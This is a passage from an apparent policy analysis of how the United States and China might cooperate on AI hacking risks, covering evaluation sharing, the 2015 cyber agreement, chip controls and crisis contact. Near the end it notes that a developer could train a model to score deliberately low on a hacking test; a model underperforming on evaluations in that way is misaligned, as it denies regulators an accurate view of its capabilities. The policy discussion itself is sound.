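Beijing may also act without American help. It drafted the October controls itself, and Webster expects it to limit releases based on how it weighs security against development. Chinese laboratories can also test models. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab evaluated 18 models for seven kinds of severe risk, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's. American advice is therefore unlikely to decide whether Beijing restricts a release, but it might help Beijing judge which releases to restrict.

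The advice would also have to reach the people who write the tests, but the official dialogue runs largely through trade negotiators. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that Washington doesn't need a single Chinese counterpart, because several Chinese institutions already do the work of an AI safety institute.

### What sharing a test gives away

RAND warns that China could use an American test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. A typical test is a set of tasks with an automatic way of checking whether the model succeeded, which is also what reinforcement learning requires. An institute that shared a thousand exploit-building tasks would therefore be supplying a thousand training exercises. Sharing them would also make the test unreliable, since a model that had practised the tasks would score misleadingly high.

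Knight and Singer suggest that the two sides discuss how to look for risks without sharing what their tests find. They could compare ways of organising red teams (groups that try to make a model misbehave) or of using one AI model to test another, while keeping their specific tactics secret. RAND considers non-technical subjects, such as incident reporting, safer still. It adds that the United States could learn from China on incident reporting, because all three of China's AI regulations in force in January 2025 required some kind of it.

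The safest subjects to discuss are often the least useful to a regulator deciding whether a developer may publish a particular model. Public tests are a reasonable compromise. Z.ai already reports its scores on CyberGym, so Americans would reveal little by explaining how they run such tests, such as how many attempts and how much computing power they allow.

RAND also worries that if American research made Chinese AI more reliable, the Chinese army might use it more. It compares this to permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared them with the Soviet Union during the Cold War but not with Pakistan, fearing that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. This is a reason to be cautious about research on reliability, but less so about hacking tests, which measure a danger without making the model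 more reliable.

### Could American support backfire?

American support might discredit the Chinese officials and scientists who already want stricter rules. Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Chinese state media have accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that if Americans used the talks to press China to restrict open models, Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

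Such pressure would also contradict American policy. The United States does not restrict its own open models, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan encourages them.

This argument is stronger against public demands than against technical contact. American officials could offer to discuss tests that they also apply to American models. Knight and Singer suggest that Britain's AI Security Institute could discuss risk management with each side separately, which would help when relations are bad. A Chinese regulator could then adopt a British method without seeming to give in to Washington.

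### Who profits if Chinese open models disappear?

American AI companies would lose their cheapest competitors, and some have lobbied for that outcome. Anthropic, which published some of the most alarming tests of GLM-5.3, also supports tighter chip controls, a position that suits its business. It argues, perhaps correctly, that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products with less safety work, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

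Uren opposes an outright ban because American users would lose cheap models that they can run privately and use for security work. KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race* reports that American technology companies of all sizes have protested against limits on Chinese open models. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said people should use excellent open-source models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this because people need chips to run these models.

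The danger can be real even if the companies describing it stand to profit, but their interest is a good reason for Washington to favour narrow measures that leave most open models available. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* supports safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, which Anthropic has also proposed. Beijing would find it harder to dismiss such a rule as protection for American companies. Singer recommends using the companies' technical expertise while keeping their interests in mind. It would also help if government institutes ran the tests that American officials cite to China.

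### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets, or knowingly support such theft, to give its companies an advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage.

*Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, has the most detailed data on what followed. From early 2013 to mid-2016, FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese interests. It counted 262 successful break-ins, including 182 at American companies, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. The number of break-ins fell from 60 in February 2013 to a handful by mid-2016, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

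The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye suggested several causes, including Xi's military reforms, public reports that exposed Chinese hackers, and American penalties such as the May 2014 charges against five Chinese officers. After the agreement, 13 groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

*2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (Chua, 2017) compares FireEye's figures with other records of attacks and concludes that the agreement was probably not a turning point but did speed up the decline in attacks. Lawfare interprets FireEye's data more favourably, as showing that the theft of American intellectual property fell steadily before the agreement and then dropped rapidly to almost nothing.

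Some of the improvement may not have been real. FireEye could count only the break-ins it knew about, and hackers may have become stealthier or chosen other victims. Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*.

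By 2018 observers disagreed about whether China was keeping its promise:

- In April, CNAS (2018) found fairly little evidence of hacking that obviously broke the agreement, partly because the terms were ambiguous.
- That spring, the US Trade Representative claimed that China had violated it, according to Mitchell (2018), in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*.
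- In July, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said most people thought it was holding, according to Mitchell (2018), in *CSIS' Lewis*.
- In September, an Australian think tank reviewed China's compliance with this agreement and similar ones with Australia and Germany. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations described its findings as "not good".
- In November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said he thought China was violating it, according to Reuters' *US accuses China of violating an anti-cyber espionage bilateral agreement* (2018).

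Supporters of engagement can fairly say that Xi's 2015 promise helped to reduce hacking for a time, but Washington was threatening sanctions just before he made it, which supports the case for pressure. Mussington's *The Missing Compliance Framework in the 2015 U.S.–China Cybersecurity Agreement* reports that comments by American officials suggested the threat helped produce the agreement. The two views are compatible, since the promise gave Beijing a way to respond to the pressure.

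A promise about publishing weights would be easier to check than the 2015 agreement. To prove a breach of that agreement, investigators had to find the hackers and show why they stole something. Anyone can download and test a published model, which Loke and Casper consider a rare advantage in international AI governance.

McGuire says no AI safety agreement with China would be verifiable. R Street points out that the Soviet Union secretly built biological weapons after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them. These are good objections to limits on secret development, but they are much weaker against limits on what companies publish. But testers could prove a breach only after the weights were public, when nobody could recall them. A promise not to publish a model also wouldn't stop Chinese agencies from using it.

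### Geneva and the price of talking

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led an American delegation of technical experts. China sent diplomats, who complained about American chip controls. The talks produced no meaningful progress.

McGuire concludes that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to obtain technology. Singer instead thinks the two sides expected to discuss different things, and that China's growing investment in safety makes better talks possible now. The Shanghai AI Lab's tests support Singer's view, but a lab's interest in safety doesn't determine whom Beijing sends to a meeting.

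This time the mismatch could come from the American side. R Street objects to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the dialogue because his department should not be setting technical norms for AI safety. MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to include senior officials and technical experts.

China still has good reason to bring up chip controls in talks. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, said in November that China needed to stop the "spiral" of new American controls, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening controls in return for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory. Singer, McGuire, and MacCarthy and Schonander all oppose such a trade. Loosening controls would be a poor way to limit hacking, because Chinese companies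 could use the chips to train stronger models and Beijing could drop its restrictions later.

McGuire would instead tighten controls until the American lead grew from about eight months to between 18 and 24. He expects China would then accept limits and keep to them, for fear that the United States would detect and punish any breach. Even if he is right, widening the lead would take time, and Chinese companies are already publishing models that can build exploits. Chip shortages also give those companies a reason to publish weights. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted in Domino Theory, warns that publicly describing Chinese AI as dependent on theft and loopholes would make technical talks harder.

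The US can hold talks with China and keep its chip controls. McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander disagree about how tight the controls should be, but they agree that the talks should not cover them. If China refused to discuss anything except chips, American officials could end the meeting and would have lost very little.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Later in 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this a model for future understandings. Each government had its own reasons for the policy, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. The two governments negotiated only when and how to announce it.

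McGuire also thinks the statement was sensible, but he doubts that it can be a template for an agreement on AI safety, because such an agreement would probably limit China's AI development. His doubt seems justified, since neither government was likely to want AI to decide on a nuclear strike. The statement therefore doesn't show that Beijing would give up something it values, such as publishing strong open models.

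Later understandings have been vaguer. Trump said he and Xi didn't go into definitions when they agreed on minimal AI safeguards in November 2026, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

A statement about testing would be more realistic than one about withholding models. Each government could say that it expects its developers to test for hacking ability before publishing weights. The American government already invites companies to submit models for testing, and DeepSeek has promised tests of its own. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin in November, argues that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before release, because incident alerts help only after something has gone wrong.

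### Contact in a crisis

Regular contact could stop one government from mistaking a criminal attack or an accident for an act by the other. This matters more with open models, since anyone could use a Chinese one in an attack. But communication lines have often failed when the two countries needed them. Kimmel recalls that after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the Chinese army didn't connect the American defence secretary's call to his counterpart.

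Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* therefore recommends regular meetings modelled on the ones the two militaries hold about safety at sea. The meetings would let officials get to know each other before something went wrong. Officials would also agree on definitions, exchange information, set rules for reporting incidents and review each incident afterwards.

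China has cancelled regular talks too, including several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. Triolo told VOA that both countries would also need to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents first. Regular contact is worth having because it takes little effort, but neither country should count on it in a crisis over Taiwan.

### Five forms of engagement

| Form | Main benefit | What the US might reveal | What outsiders could verify |
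|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | Chinese rules that measure hacking skill, not just size | Little, if testers discuss public tests and keep their own tasks secret | Scores of published models |
| Common capability thresholds | A clear limit for developers | Which abilities American officials fear most | Whether a model exceeds the limit, but usually only after publication |
| Advance warning of releases | Time to test models and repair flaws | American companies' release plans, if both sides give warnings | Whether the warning came in time |
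| Coordinated repair of flaws | Safer software, whatever China releases | Unrepaired flaws, unless reports go only to the software's maintainers | Which repairs appeared, but not which flaws a government kept secret |
| Contacts between outside experts | Trust and early news of policy changes | Little, if participants are careful | Almost nothing |

Common thresholds would be the hardest to agree on. Suppose both governments told developers not to publish any model that built full exploits in more than 10% of ExploitBench attempts. That rule would block GLM-5.3, which scored about 12%, and allow Kimi K3, which built none in government tests. But the scores depend on how much computing power the testers use, and a developer could train its model to do badly on the test. The US would also have to accept the same limit for American open models. MacCarthy and Schonander would have the two governments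 discuss such limits only after they had built some trust.

Advance warning is easier, but it might add little. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 eleven days before the planned release of its weights. A longer warning would help mainly if defenders could use the model in the meantime.

Outside experts from China and the West already talk to each other. Kimmel cites Concordia AI's count of 12 unofficial dialogues between the two sides. These experts can't commit their governments, but they can discuss ideas that officials can't yet endorse.

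Kimmel also asked seven former American officials who had dealt with China, and six people involved in unofficial dialogues or AI safety, to rate 12 possible subjects for official talks. The former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. Subjects such as biological weapons scored higher when Kimmel combined feasibility with importance. The groups were tiny and came mostly from his own contacts, but the former officials' favorable rating of software repair is notable because they were generally more pessimistic than the other group.

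Repairing open-source software is probably the best place for the two countries to start cooperating on hacking risks. Both use much of the same software, and testers could report flaws directly to its maintainers, so that neither government learned of them first. Regulators could agree on common rules for these reports without asking China to withhold a model or the United States to share its tests. Organisations that installed the repairs would be protected against those flaws even if Beijing allowed the release of every future model.
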